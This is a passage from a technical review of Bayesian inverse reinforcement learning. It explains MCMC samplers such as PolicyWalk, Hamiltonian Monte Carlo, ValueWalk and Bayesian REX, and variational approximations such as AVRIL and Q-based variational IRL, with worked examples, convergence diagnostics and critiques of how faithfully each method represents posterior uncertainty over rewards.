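The theorem therefore avoids an exponential number of steps by keeping the range of the log-likelihood constant. That range also limits how much the observer can learn from the demonstrations, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior cannot exceed it. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the limit is 20 for all the rewards together. In an environment with 1,000 states, that is at most 0.02 per reward on average, so most rewards keep almost exactly their prior distribution. Even then, the O notation omits a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The guaranteed number of steps is practical only if b is around 1 or 2, when the most probable reward is at most three to seven times as probable as the least probable.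 Adding the missing normaliser would at most double the range and would not change this conclusion.

The proof uses N for both the number of states and the number of observed actions. With k observations, b becomes 2βk·Rmax/(1 − γ), so Rmax would also have to shrink as k grew.

Rescaling the rewards afterwards, as Ramachandran and Amir suggest, does not extend the guarantee to sharp posteriors. To keep the expert as consistent as intended, the observer would have to raise β as Rmax shrinks, and b depends on the product β·Rmax. With 100 states, 100 observations and Rmax = 0.01, raising β from 1 to 100 would raise b from 20 to 2,000. PolicyWalk may still mix well on such a posterior, since the theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of steps, but the proof does not guarantee it.

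### Staying near the demonstrations

PolicyWalk proposes changes to every state's reward equally often, including states far from those the expert visited. Changing a distant state's reward hardly alters the posterior, so the sampler accepts most of these changes, but they provide little information. *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* (How and Michini, 2012) concentrates the proposals on states similar to those the expert visited. Its algorithm gives each state a relevance score between 0 and 1, based on its similarity to the demonstrated states. It then picks a state at random and, with probability equal to the state's score, proposes a change to its reward.

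The test environment was a 15 × 15 grid divided into five rooms, with 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The modified sampler needed roughly a tenth as many iterations as PolicyWalk to settle, and its rewards left about half as many of the expert's actions unexplained.

The changes that produce these gains also make the posterior's width misleading. Each reward starts at the peak of its prior, and a state with a relevance score of 0.001 gets a thousandth as many proposals as a state with a score of 1. In a run of ordinary length, the low-scoring state's reward barely moves, so it looks well known because the demonstrations contain so little information about it. The fast version also uses a cooling schedule, which raises the posterior ratio to a power that starts at 25 and increases during the run. A Gaussian raised to the 25th power is a fifth as wide as the original. The method therefore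 works well for finding one plausible reward quickly, but its samples do not measure uncertainty.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A random walk must take small steps to stay where the posterior is high, and it often doubles back. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the slope of the posterior to travel much further before each proposal is accepted or rejected. Simon Duane and three colleagues introduced it in 1987 for simulations in particle physics. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011) compares it to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface. The puck's position is the vector of reward weights w, and the height of the surface is U(w) = −log p(w|D), so probable weights lie in valleys.

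Each iteration gives the puck a random push by drawing a momentum m, with one independent standard normal value per weight. The sampler then simulates its path in short steps of size ε:

m ← m − (ε/2)∇U(w)

w ← w + εm

m ← m − (ε/2)∇U(w)

After L steps, the sampler compares the total energy H = U(w) + m·m/2 at the two ends of the path and accepts the endpoint with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). A frictionless puck conserves energy, so with an exact simulation the sampler would always accept the endpoint. The short steps introduce some error, but it usually does not build up along the path. In one of Neal's examples, the energy rose by 0.41 over 25 steps, which gives a 66% chance of acceptance.

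Neal compared a random walk with HMC on a two-dimensional Gaussian with a correlation of 0.98, which forms a ridge about ten times as long as it is wide. A random walk with moves about as long as the ridge is wide needs around 100 accepted moves to reach a nearly independent point, because the distance it covers grows only with the square root of the number of moves. HMC keeps moving in the same direction, so a path of 20 steps crossed most of the ridge, and the sampler rejected only 9% of the paths. Neal adds that a random walk with very large proposals does about as well here despite rejecting 94% of them, but only because the Gaussian is narrow in a single direction. On a Gaussian with 100 dimensions and widths from 0.01 to 1, HMC's estimates of most of the means had about a tenth of the random walk's error for similar computation.

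HMC is more sensitive to its settings than a random walk. If the step size ε exceeds about twice the width of the posterior's narrowest direction, the simulated trajectory diverges and the sampler rejects nearly every proposal. If the path is too long, the trajectory turns around and may end near its starting point. The widely used No-U-Turn sampler (NUTS) chooses the path length automatically. Mukherjee and Vats (2026), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies*, note that ready-made software has spread HMC widely but made its inner workings harder for users to understand. Neal warns that HMC is no better than other local methods at finding isolated peaks, such as those a Beta prior can create along a ridge.

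Applying HMC to rewards poses a further difficulty because computing U requires Q*, so the sampler must plan at every step of the path. Once the optimal policy is known, the gradient is easy to compute, since Q* is linear in the reward as long as that policy stays optimal. Bajgar and colleagues built an HMC sampler of this kind, PolicyWalk-HMC, mainly to separate the benefit of HMC from the benefit of their own idea of avoiding planning altogether.

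### ValueWalk

ValueWalk, the 2024 sampler used in the 3 × 3 grid experiment, runs its Markov chain over Q-values because it can compute the reward from them without planning. For a candidate table Q, it computes the posterior density as follows.

1. Find the action with the highest Q-value in each state.
2. Build a matrix P̄ whose entry for (s,a) and (s′,a′) is T(s′|s,a) if a′ is the best action in s′, and 0 otherwise.
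3. Compute the reward R = (I − γP̄)Q, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Compute the prior density of Q as p_R(R)·det(I − γP̄).
5. Compute the likelihood of the demonstrations directly from Q with the Boltzmann formula, and multiply it by the prior.

HMC uses this density to move through Q-space, and it accepts or rejects each candidate Q together with its reward.

For the cleaning robot, list the actions in the order wait, go, charge, with Q-values of 8.1, 9 and 10. Going is the best action in the hall, so

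I − 0.9P̄ = [[1, −0.9, 0], [0, 1, −0.9], [0, 0, 0.1]]

Multiplying this matrix by the Q-values gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, as it should.

The determinant is needed because the prior is a density over rewards, while the chain moves through Q-values. Here it equals 0.1, so a small region of Q-space corresponds to a region of reward space with a tenth of the volume. If waiting had the higher Q-value, the first row of the matrix would be [0.1, 0, 0] and the determinant would be 0.01. Omitting the determinant would make rewards that favour waiting ten times too probable relative to rewards that favour going. With no demonstrations and a prior symmetric around zero, the probability that going is best would then be 9% instead of the correct 50%.

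Bajgar and colleagues nevertheless found that omitting the determinant made no significant difference to their samples, probably because it changes only when the optimal policy changes, so it is nearly constant once the demonstrations have determined that policy. Keeping the determinant is safer when there are few demonstrations. Their implementation also replaces the strict choice of the best action with a softmax, because HMC needs a differentiable function. The reward formula and the determinant then become approximations, which improve as the softmax gets sharper.

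If rewards depend only on the state, ValueWalk samples one value per state, so there are as many values as rewards. In the robot example, raising both rewards by 1 raises both state values by 10, while the difference between the two values is still d − h. The ridge is therefore ten times longer but no wider, and HMC needs about ten times as many steps to travel along it. But each step takes far less computation because it involves no planning, and ValueWalk needed less time per effective sample than either version of PolicyWalk on all three grid sizes that Bajgar and colleagues tried.

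They prove that if the chain over Q-values satisfies detailed balance, so does the resulting chain over rewards. They also compared 1,000 ValueWalk samples from the 3 × 3 grid with a million PolicyWalk samples, which were much more strongly correlated with one another. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, found no significant difference for any of the nine rewards, with every p-value above 0.2. Two samplers that work so differently are unlikely to share a programming error. But with 1,000 independent draws, the test would usually miss gaps smaller than about four percentage points, and because it examines one reward at a time, it cannot detect errors in the correlations between rewards. The match is also no evidence that the expert model is correct, since both samplers assume the same one.

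In environments with continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that outputs Q-values, and it computes rewards at a chosen set of states and actions. In the experiments, it had no model of the environment, so it used the recorded next state instead of an average over possible next states. If the environment is random, the inferred reward then partly reflects that randomness. This version also omits the determinant, so its samples follow the exact posterior less closely than those from the grid. Even so, on three standard control tasks, the method gave higher probability to the expert's actions in 100 held-out trajectories when it had more demonstrations, and its predictions became more certain.

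### Bayesian REX

Another way to avoid planning is to collect different data. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, start from trajectories and judgements about which of two is better. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), gives the probability that someone prefers trajectory j to trajectory i as

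exp(βw·Φ_j) / (exp(βw·Φ_i) + exp(βw·Φ_j))

where Φ is the sum of the features over all the states in a trajectory. These sums don't depend on w, so the program computes them once. Testing a new weight vector then takes one short multiplication per trajectory, with no Q-values and no model of the environment.

For Atari games, Brown and colleagues trained a neural network to turn four consecutive screen images into 64 features. Its training tasks included predicting the player's action, predicting the next features, estimating the time between two moments, reconstructing the screen and ranking demonstrations. They then froze the network and sampled only the 64 weights that combine its features into a reward. Each game had 12 demonstrations, which give 66 pairs. The preferences came from the true scores, so they were less noisy than human judgements would be.

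An agent trained on the posterior's average reward beat the best demonstration in all five games. In Beam Rider it averaged 5,505 points, compared with 1,332 for the best demonstration. It also beat T-REX, a similar method that returns a single reward function, in three games.

Brown and colleagues also compared Bayesian REX with ordinary Bayesian IRL on random 6 × 6 grids. With 30 ranked random trajectories, Bayesian REX lost an average of 0.006 relative to the optimal return, the same as Bayesian IRL given 30 optimal demonstrations. When Bayesian IRL received the random trajectories instead, it lost about 3.2, because it treated random moves as an expert's choices. Bayesian IRL did better when only optimal demonstrations were available, losing 0.006 after 30 demonstrations, while Bayesian REX lost 0.034.

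The posterior also helped identify a bad policy. In Beam Rider, an agent that did nothing survived until the emulator timed out after almost 100,000 steps. Its average predicted return was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best of four partly trained agents, although its true score was 0. The fifth percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, whereas every trained agent had a positive fifth percentile. In Breakout, the fifth percentile was misleading. It was −370 for an agent that was trained on the most probable reward and scored 401, but 1 for an agent that never released the ball and scored 0. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked run from each agent, the fifth percentile rose to 289 for the trained agent and fell to −13.5 for the other.

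The uncertainties are this large partly because the demonstrations constrain few directions in weight space. Only differences between the vectors Φ affect the likelihood, and 12 vectors have at most 11 independent differences, even if someone ranks all 66 pairs. The likelihood is therefore constant along at least 53 independent directions in the 64-dimensional weight space. The spread in those directions comes from the prior, and it matters most for behaviour unlike any of the demonstrations, such as doing nothing for 100,000 steps. This spread reflects too little data and not necessarily structural ambiguity, since new kinds of trajectory can constrain some of those directions, as the two extra runs in Breakout did.

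Brown and colleagues set both β and the length of w to 1. With β fixed, doubling w doubles the log-odds of every preference, although they describe the ranking likelihood as unaffected by rescaling the reward. Setting both values therefore assumes a particular reliability for the preferences, and this affects the width of the posterior even in directions where the rankings are informative.

### Checking convergence

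A chain that has explored only part of the posterior gives no warning by itself. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend running at least four chains from widely spread starting points and comparing them with a statistic called R̂:

R̂ = √(total variance / average variance within a chain)

Split-R̂ divides each chain in half, so that drift within a chain shows up as a difference between the averages of its two halves. If the variance within each half is 0.25 and the averages of the halves have a variance of 0.75, the total variance is 1 and R̂ = √(1/0.25) = 2. R̂ is close to 1 when all the halves have nearly the same average.

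Many users accepted R̂ values up to 1.1, but Vehtari and colleagues found this too lenient. In simulations where one of four chains had a third of the variance of the others, as if it had missed the tails of the distribution, the traditional R̂ stayed well below 1.1. Their version replaces the samples with their ranks and also compares the chains' spreads, and they require a value below 1.01. ValueWalk's samples from the 3 × 3 grid had an R̂ of at most 1.01 for every reward.

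Chains can agree and still contain too little information. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate a quantity as well as the chains do, and Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least 400. They advise checking it separately for the tails when reporting intervals, because a chain can explore the centre of a distribution well but its extremes badly.

With the settings used in Bayesian REX, the effective number of samples can be far below the raw count. In every game except Seaquest, the sampler took 200,000 steps and moved each of the 64 weights by about 0.005 per step. If the posterior were flat and the sampler accepted every move, successive weight vectors would have a correlation of about 1 − 63 × 0.005²/2 = 0.9992, so each effective sample would take roughly 2,500 steps. The whole run would then be equivalent to about 80 independent draws, with only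 about four below the fifth percentile. Brown and colleagues kept every 20th sample, which saves storage but adds no information.

### Why ridges slow a random walk

More demonstrations can make sampling harder. In the example with two reward weights, the ridge's length stays at 1 as the number of measurements n grows, while its width shrinks to 1/√(1 + 2n). A random walk needs a number of moves proportional to the square of the length-to-width ratio, whereas HMC needs a number of steps proportional to the ratio itself.

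| Measurements | Width of ridge | Random-walk moves to cross its length | HMC steps to cross its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | about 20 | about 5 |
| 100 | 0.07 | about 200 | about 14 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | about 20,000 | about 140 |

PolicyWalk has the same problem because it changes one weight at a time, which moves the chain off a diagonal ridge unless δ is small. If the prior is uniform and unbounded, the ridge is infinitely long and the chains never converge.

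Chains can give nearly the same estimate of w₁ − w₂ but different estimates of w₁ + w₂, so it matters which quantities the user checks. Their predictions of the expert's behaviour in the original environment would still be reliable, but predictions for a new environment might not be.

An observer who has estimated the posterior covariance, for example from a short first run, can rescale the weights so that the ridge becomes roughly circular. Neal shows that giving the HMC momentum a matching covariance has the same effect. A simpler method works for directions known to be unidentified. The posterior factors into p(x|D) p(y|x), where only x affects behaviour, so the chain needs to sample only x, and the observer can draw y from its prior given each sampled x. In the two-weight example, the chain would sample the difference, and each sum would be an independent draw from a normal distribution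 with variance 2.

When the rationality coefficient β is unknown, the likelihood has a curved ridge because behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward R. Linear rescaling cannot straighten this ridge, but sampling β and βR instead of β and R does. The prior must then include the Jacobian determinant of this change of variables to leave the posterior unchanged.

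## Faster approximations and how faithful they are

Sampling Q-values instead of rewards makes each step of a chain cheap, but a chain still needs thousands of steps, which is too many when the states are images. Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. It takes a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians, and looks for the member q that maximises

E_q[log p(D|R)] − KL(q‖p)

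The first term is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, averaged over rewards R drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior p, which penalises any departure from the prior that doesn't improve the fit. If the family contained every distribution, the maximising q would be the exact posterior.

The first term is hard to compute for rewards because every R drawn from q has its own Q-values, and the optimiser also needs the derivatives of those Q-values with respect to R. Each fast method avoids this computation in a different way, and the choice affects how wide its posterior is.

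### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL). They had hospital records in mind, where nobody can try out a half-trained policy on patients. One neural network gives a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v for the reward in each state. Another gives a single table of Q-values. For each recorded step from (s,a) to (s′,a′), the Q-values imply a reward

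δ = Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′)

and the program trains both networks to maximise the sum over all steps of

log π_Q(a|s) − KL(N(μ,v)‖prior) + λ log N(δ; μ,v)

The first term is the Boltzmann log-probability of the expert's action. The last term, weighted by λ, is a soft Bellman constraint that is high when the implied reward δ is plausible under the reward network's Gaussian.

AVRIL never has to plan. On intensive-care records, it matched clinicians' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the five methods Chan and van der Schaar compared it with. But they call this shortcut "theoretically suspect", because a table of Q-values belongs to one reward function and cannot represent a distribution of them. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) raises a related problem: AVRIL changes the reward and the Q-values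 at once, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning holds the reward fixed while it fits Q-values.

### Why a single Q-function removes variance

A table of optimal Q-values determines every expected reward, so a method that keeps only one table should have no uncertainty about the reward. Adding 10 to each of the cleaning robot's Q-values raises every reward by 1 without changing the predicted behaviour. An exact posterior includes both the original table and the raised one, but AVRIL keeps only one.

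AVRIL still reports a variance, because its constraint is soft. A short calculation shows what sets it. Suppose the constraint holds on average, so that μ = δ, and let the prior have standard deviation σ₀. The terms that contain v are then

½ log v − v/(2σ₀²) − (λ/2) log v

The maximum is at v = (1 − λ)σ₀², which depends on neither the number of demonstrations nor the expert's choices. Another visit to the same state repeats all three terms, so a hundred visits give the same width as one. If λ is 1 or more, there is no maximum at a positive v, and the variance keeps shrinking throughout training. A gap between μ and δ makes v larger, but the increase reflects only disagreement between the two networks.

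Chan and van der Schaar illustrate their posterior on a small grid. The standard deviation is high in cells the expert seldom visited and low elsewhere, as it should be. However, their maps are rescaled and include no exact posterior for comparison, so they don't show whether the standard deviations are the right size.

Bajgar and colleagues made that comparison in 2024 on the 3 × 3 grid with the −30 cell. In some cells AVRIL's posterior was about four times narrower than the sampled one, and it assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of the goal and the −30 cell. The −30 cell's estimated reward was no lower than that of most other cells. The expert never entered that cell, and the original AVRIL was not given the transition probabilities, so it could not infer the low reward from the expert's detour. Adding those probabilities fixed this error. On two of three control tasks,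 more demonstrations did not consistently improve AVRIL's predictions of held-out actions and tended to make them less certain.

In their 2026 study, Bajgar and colleagues repeated the test on another 3 × 3 grid, with a reward of 100 at the goal, −30 at an obstacle and a prior standard deviation of 66. They gave AVRIL the transition probabilities. With λ = 0.2, AVRIL's posterior standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine cells, where sampling gave values between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight cells. With λ = 0.1, the posterior was almost the same as the prior.

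The formula for v may explain the abrupt change. Rewards here depend only on the state, and there are five actions. If the modified program counts the divergence from the prior once per state but the constraint once per action, the variance becomes (1 − 5λ)σ₀², which reaches zero at λ = 0.2. This is a guess about the code, but it fits all three results. In any case, a user who saw a standard deviation of 0.2 would learn nothing from it about how well the demonstrations determine the reward, because the value is an effect of λ.

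### Learning the likelihood from solved tasks

Kernel density Bayesian IRL avoids planning during inference by estimating the likelihood from examples. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the observer already has demonstrations from several training tasks whose rewards R_j are known. For instance, doctors' notes may state the goal of a treatment. The method estimates the probability of a state-action pair under a new reward R as a weighted average over the training examples:

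p̂(s,a|R) = Σ_j K((s,a),(s_j,a_j)) K′(R,R_j) / Σ_j K′(R,R_j)

The kernels K and K′ are bell-shaped functions that give more weight to closer examples. According to an earlier abstract of *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the method has a computational advantage because the number of planning problems no longer depends on the number of sampling steps.

Suppose the training robots had dock rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1 and a reward of 0 in the hall. They go to the dock in 50%, 71% and 86% of their decisions. For a dock reward of 1.5, narrow kernels average the last two rates and predict 78%, close to the true 79%. For a dock reward of 5, narrow kernels use the nearest training robot's rate and predict 86%, but the true rate is 99%. All dock rewards well above 2 get nearly the same likelihood, so the posterior keeps the prior's shape there. This flat region comes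 from the choice of training tasks, and more demonstrations of the new task would not remove it.

Mandyam and colleagues prove two large-sample results. If the training rewards cover the whole reward space and the kernels narrow at a suitable rate, the estimated likelihood converges to the true one. If the demonstrations of the new task also increase without limit, the posterior concentrates on rewards that predict nearly the same behaviour as the true reward. The second result requires a bounded reward space and a prior that doesn't exclude the true reward. It gives no convergence rate, so users can't use it to work out how wide the posterior should be after 50 demonstrations. The posterior also need not narrow within the set of equivalent rewards, where the prior still determines the spread.

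The experiments are far from these conditions. With a Gaussian kernel and Euclidean distance, which the paper uses, each weight is proportional to

exp(−‖R − R_j‖²/2h′) = exp(−‖R‖²/2h′) · exp(R·R_j/h′) · exp(−‖R_j‖²/2h′)

where h′ sets the kernel's width. The factor with ‖R‖² is the same for every training task and cancels in the average. The likelihood therefore depends on R only through the differences R·(R_j − R_k), and with T training rewards there are at most T − 1 independent ones. Along every other direction, the likelihood is exactly flat.

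In a test on a 2 × 2 grid, the true reward was (0, 0, 0, 1) and the training rewards were (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Under the formula, the demonstrations could affect only the difference between the first two cells' rewards, so the posteriors for the other two cells, including the goal, should have matched the uniform prior. But Mandyam and colleagues report a posterior concentrated near the truth, which must have a source other than the formula and the two training rewards. On a 5 × 5 grid with three training rewards, the demonstrations can affect the posterior in at most two of 25 directions under the formula. The posterior mean was highest in the correct corner but wrong in several other cells. The method is better suited to problems with few weights and many training tasks. Covering every combination of five possible values for nine rewards would take about two million tasks.

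The method can also make the posterior too narrow because it estimates the distribution of states as well as actions and treats each recorded step as independent evidence. Suppose a robot goes to the dock at once and then charges for nine steps. The robot made only one choice, so the exact likelihood favours a dock reward of 1 over a reward of 0 by 0.71 to 0.5, or 1.4 to 1. Charging makes up about 86% of ten-step records when the reward is 1 and 80% when it is 0, so counting the nine charging steps separately raises the ratio to about 1.9 to 1.

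Mandyam and colleagues treat a more concentrated posterior as a better one, and their method produced a narrower posterior than ordinary Bayesian IRL did. Some of that narrowing may be justified, because the training tasks provide information about how consistent the experts are, whereas the ordinary method fixed that consistency at β = 1. But if the ordinary method had used the correct model of the experts, the training tasks would have added no information about the new reward, and any posterior narrower than the ordinary one would have been wrong.

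### A correlated Gaussian over Q-values

Q-based variational IRL, which Bajgar and colleagues presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026, keeps the uncertainty about Q-values that AVRIL discards. On small grids, it fits a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. In larger environments, a neural network gives each state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space, and pairs close together in that space have highly correlated Q-values.

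To get from Q-values to rewards, the method approximates the best next Q-value by a Gaussian. It uses formulas that Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave for the maximum of two correlated Gaussians X and Y. If ω is the standard deviation of X − Y and ν = (μ_X − μ_Y)/ω, the mean of the maximum is

E[max(X,Y)] = μ_X Φ(ν) + μ_Y Φ(−ν) + ω φ(ν)

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. A similar formula gives the variance. For more than two actions, the program takes one more action at a time and treats each intermediate maximum as Gaussian, which is no longer exact. Philipp Hennig's *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009) recovers Clark's formulas as the special case in which nothing else is known about the maximum.

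Suppose the robot's Q-values for going and waiting have means of 9 and 8.1, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.9. Then ν = 1 and the maximum has a mean of 9.07, slightly above 9 because waiting might be better. The implied reward for waiting is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9.07 = −0.07. Now suppose each Q-value has a standard deviation of 7.1, mostly from the unknown level they share. An approximation that treated the Q-values as independent would set ω to 10, put the mean of the maximum at 12.6 and infer a reward of −3.2 for waiting.

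If V is the Gaussian for the best next Q-value and the next state is certain, the implied reward is also Gaussian, with variance

Var(R) = Var(Q) − 2γ Cov(Q,V) + γ² Var(V)

The covariance cancels most of the shared uncertainty. To compute it, the program treats V as a weighted average of the next Q-values, with more weight on actions that are more likely to be best. Bajgar and colleagues also tried replacing the maximum with the Q-value of the action that has the highest mean. On a 3 × 3 grid, this caused errors in only two cells, where the best next action was uncertain. They recommend starting with this substitution when programming the method.

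The Boltzmann probabilities, averaged over uncertain Q-values, have no closed form either. Bajgar and colleagues use an approximation that Lu, Ie and Sha proposed in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020). For two actions whose Q-values differ by m on average, with standard deviation ω, the better action has probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βm/√(1 + 3β²ω²/π²)))

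Uncertainty moves the prediction towards 50%. With β = 1 and m = ω = 0.9, the formula gives 69%, while numerical integration gives 68%. Without uncertainty, the prediction would be 71%.

### Comparison with a sampled posterior

Bajgar and colleagues tested both variational methods on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. They drew each cell's reward from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and used the same Gaussian as the prior. Each observer received five demonstrations of length five from a Boltzmann expert with β = 2. The reference was 5,000 samples per grid from ValueWalk, the sampler that works with Q-values.

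| Measure | ValueWalk | Q-based | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the ValueWalk posterior | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| True rewards inside 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Difference from ValueWalk's action predictions | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

The distance in the first row is roughly how far probability would have to move, in units of reward, to turn one distribution into the other. For comparison, putting all the probability at the prior mean would give a distance of 2.4 from the prior. AVRIL's Gaussians were too narrow, and their centres were biased towards the prior mean. If the centres had been right, the Gaussians would have to be 2.3 times too narrow to give coverage of 52.1%.

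Bajgar and colleagues built both the Q-based method and the reference sampler, so they had an interest in the result. They did help AVRIL by giving it the transition probabilities, which its original version does not use, and a value of λ that minimised its distance from the reference on ten separate grids. But the test also suits the Q-based method, because the prior is Gaussian, like the method's approximation, and the observer knows the correct prior and β. Independent evidence about AVRIL is limited and mixed. On the 2 × 2 grid, Mandyam and colleagues found its posterior too wide, with a nearly uniform distribution in one cell. AVRIL's posterior can be too wide or too narrow because its width depends on λ. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bajgar, Gould and colleagues had already decided against using AVRIL to choose queries because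 its uncertainty estimates were unreliable.

### What interval coverage can hide

Coverage close to 90% is weaker evidence of a faithful posterior than it appears, because a method that ignores the demonstrations and returns the prior has perfect coverage if the true rewards come from that prior. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images* (2025) makes this point about galaxy and star catalogues. The problem is greater here because 25 recorded steps can visit at most 25 of the 64 cells, so a good posterior stays close to the prior in most cells. AVRIL could have reached about 90% coverage with a λ low enough to return the prior everywhere.

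The prior alone would score an average log density of −2.52. ValueWalk's posterior improves on this by only 0.09, so there was little to learn from the demonstrations. The Q-based method's posterior improves on it by 0.08, nearly as much as ValueWalk's. AVRIL scores far below the prior.

The Q-based method does less well in the last row of the table. Its predicted action probabilities differ from ValueWalk's by 0.207 on average, so about 21% of the probability is on different actions. AVRIL's difference is only slightly larger. A method can therefore have good intervals for individual rewards and still predict choices quite differently from the exact posterior, because checking those intervals doesn't test correlations between rewards.

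*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) proposes a stronger test that needs no reference sampler. The tester draws a reward from the prior, simulates demonstrations, fits the method and records where the true reward ranks among the posterior samples. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. A method that ignores the data and returns the prior passes this test too, but ranking the likelihood of the demonstrations as well would expose it. The true reward usually explains its own demonstrations better than random draws from the prior do, so its likelihood would rank high too often.

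### What more demonstrations might reveal

The Q-based method's training objective may cause an error that 25 recorded steps are too few to expose. Standard variational inference averages the log-probability of each action over q. Bajgar and colleagues instead take the logarithm of the average probability, which their closed-form approximation supplies, so the fit to the demonstrations depends on q only through its predicted action probabilities. A small difference in Q-values with no uncertainty can give the same prediction as a larger difference with a lot of uncertainty, and the two then differ in the objective only by their divergence from the prior.

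Consider an expert who repeatedly chooses between two actions, after which nothing else happens, so that each Q-value is simply a reward. Give both rewards independent standard normal priors and set β = 1. The difference between them has a prior standard deviation of 1.41. If the expert takes the first action 71.1% of the time, unlimited data show that the difference is 0.9, and the exact posterior shrinks to that point. The published objective with its closed-form approximation gives

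v = 2/(1 + 3 × 0.9²/π²) ≈ 1.6

The mean stays at 1.10 and the standard deviation at 1.27, however many choices the observer sees. Someone who applied the usual test, adding demonstrations to see whether the standard deviation keeps shrinking, would conclude that the difference was unidentified, even though behaviour determines it exactly.

Bajgar and colleagues do not report this effect, and it should be small when the expert visits most states once or never, as in their grids. Testing a small environment with hundreds of demonstrations per state would show how serious it is. Averaging the log-probability instead would avoid the error, but this requires random samples of the Q-values, and Bajgar and colleagues found training with such samples unstable and slow.

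### Atari games

Bajgar and colleagues also trained the Q-based method on screen images from two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders, with 20 demonstrations of each. No sampler can produce a reference posterior for problems this large, so they measured game scores and the log-likelihood of held-out expert actions, neither of which shows whether the spread over rewards is right.

The Q-based method had the best log-likelihood in both games, at −2.09 in Pong and −5.19 in Space Invaders, compared with −8.79 and −18.62 for AVRIL. If these are averages per action, as in the study's other experiments, choosing uniformly among each game's six actions would score −1.79, better than any of the methods. The Q-based method was therefore less overconfident than the other methods but still assigned very low probability to some of the expert's actions.

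At this scale, the posterior's width also depends on settings that the grid experiments did not involve. In large environments, Bajgar and colleagues' objective has a weight on the divergence from the prior, although they count the absence of a parameter like AVRIL's λ among their method's advantages. The program processes only a small batch of states at a time, so Bayes' theorem no longer fixes the balance between the prior and the demonstrations. A higher weight keeps the posterior closer to the prior. For the Atari games, Bajgar and colleagues also set the prior standard deviation to 0.5 by hand, to match the size of the rewards. Even without a reference posterior, a user can refit the model with the weight and the prior standard deviation doubled to see how much of the width comes from those two choices.

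## Data and assumptions that narrow the ambiguity

Refitting a model with a different prior shows where the posterior's width comes from but adds no information about the expert. More demonstrations in the same environment reduce the uncertainty due to a small sample, but only outside knowledge about the reward or behaviour under different conditions can narrow the posterior along the shaping directions.

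### Two environments with one reward

Suppose two soft-optimal experts share a reward but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. The first expert's behaviour hides a change u to the reward only if u is a shaping term in the first environment, and the second expert's behaviour hides it only if u is a shaping term in the second. Both hide it only if there are functions w and w̃ such that

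u(s,a) = w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment. Only the shaping terms common to both environments remain unidentified. A Bayesian observer needs no special step to get this result. The likelihoods of the two records multiply, so their curvature matrices add, and a direction is flat in the sum only if it is flat in both.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves both experts' behavior unchanged. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation above forces w or w̃ to be constant. They prove that unlimited data from such a pair determine the reward up to a constant, as long as some reward fits both experts. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 equations and 20 unknowns (the values of w and w̃ in each state), so most pairs qualify if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

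Take the earlier example with two states and the actions stay and switch, and add a second expert with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. A common shaping term must satisfy

stay in 1: 0.1w₁ = 0.5w̃₁

stay in 2: 0.1w₂ = 0.5w̃₂

leave 1: w₁ − 0.9w₂ = w̃₁ − 0.5w̃₂

The first two lines make each w̃ a fifth of the corresponding w. The third then becomes 0.8w₁ = 0.8w₂, so only constants are left. The four rewards that produced identical behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9 now make different predictions:

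| Reward | Stays in 1 at γ = 0.9 | Stays in 1 at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The future has no value | 80% | 80% |
| Reward depends only on the state | 80% | 68% |
| Staying pays 0 | 80% | 99.9% |
| Switching pays 0 | 80% | 75% |

The second expert helps much less if its discount factor is 0.89. The first two rewards then predict 80% and 79.75%, and the observer would need about 26,000 of the expert's decisions just to reduce the standard error to the size of that gap. Cao and colleagues warn that their result is stable only if the system of equations is well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies cause only small errors in the solution. When two environments are nearly identical, the observer could tell the rewards apart with enough data, but may be unable to collect that much.

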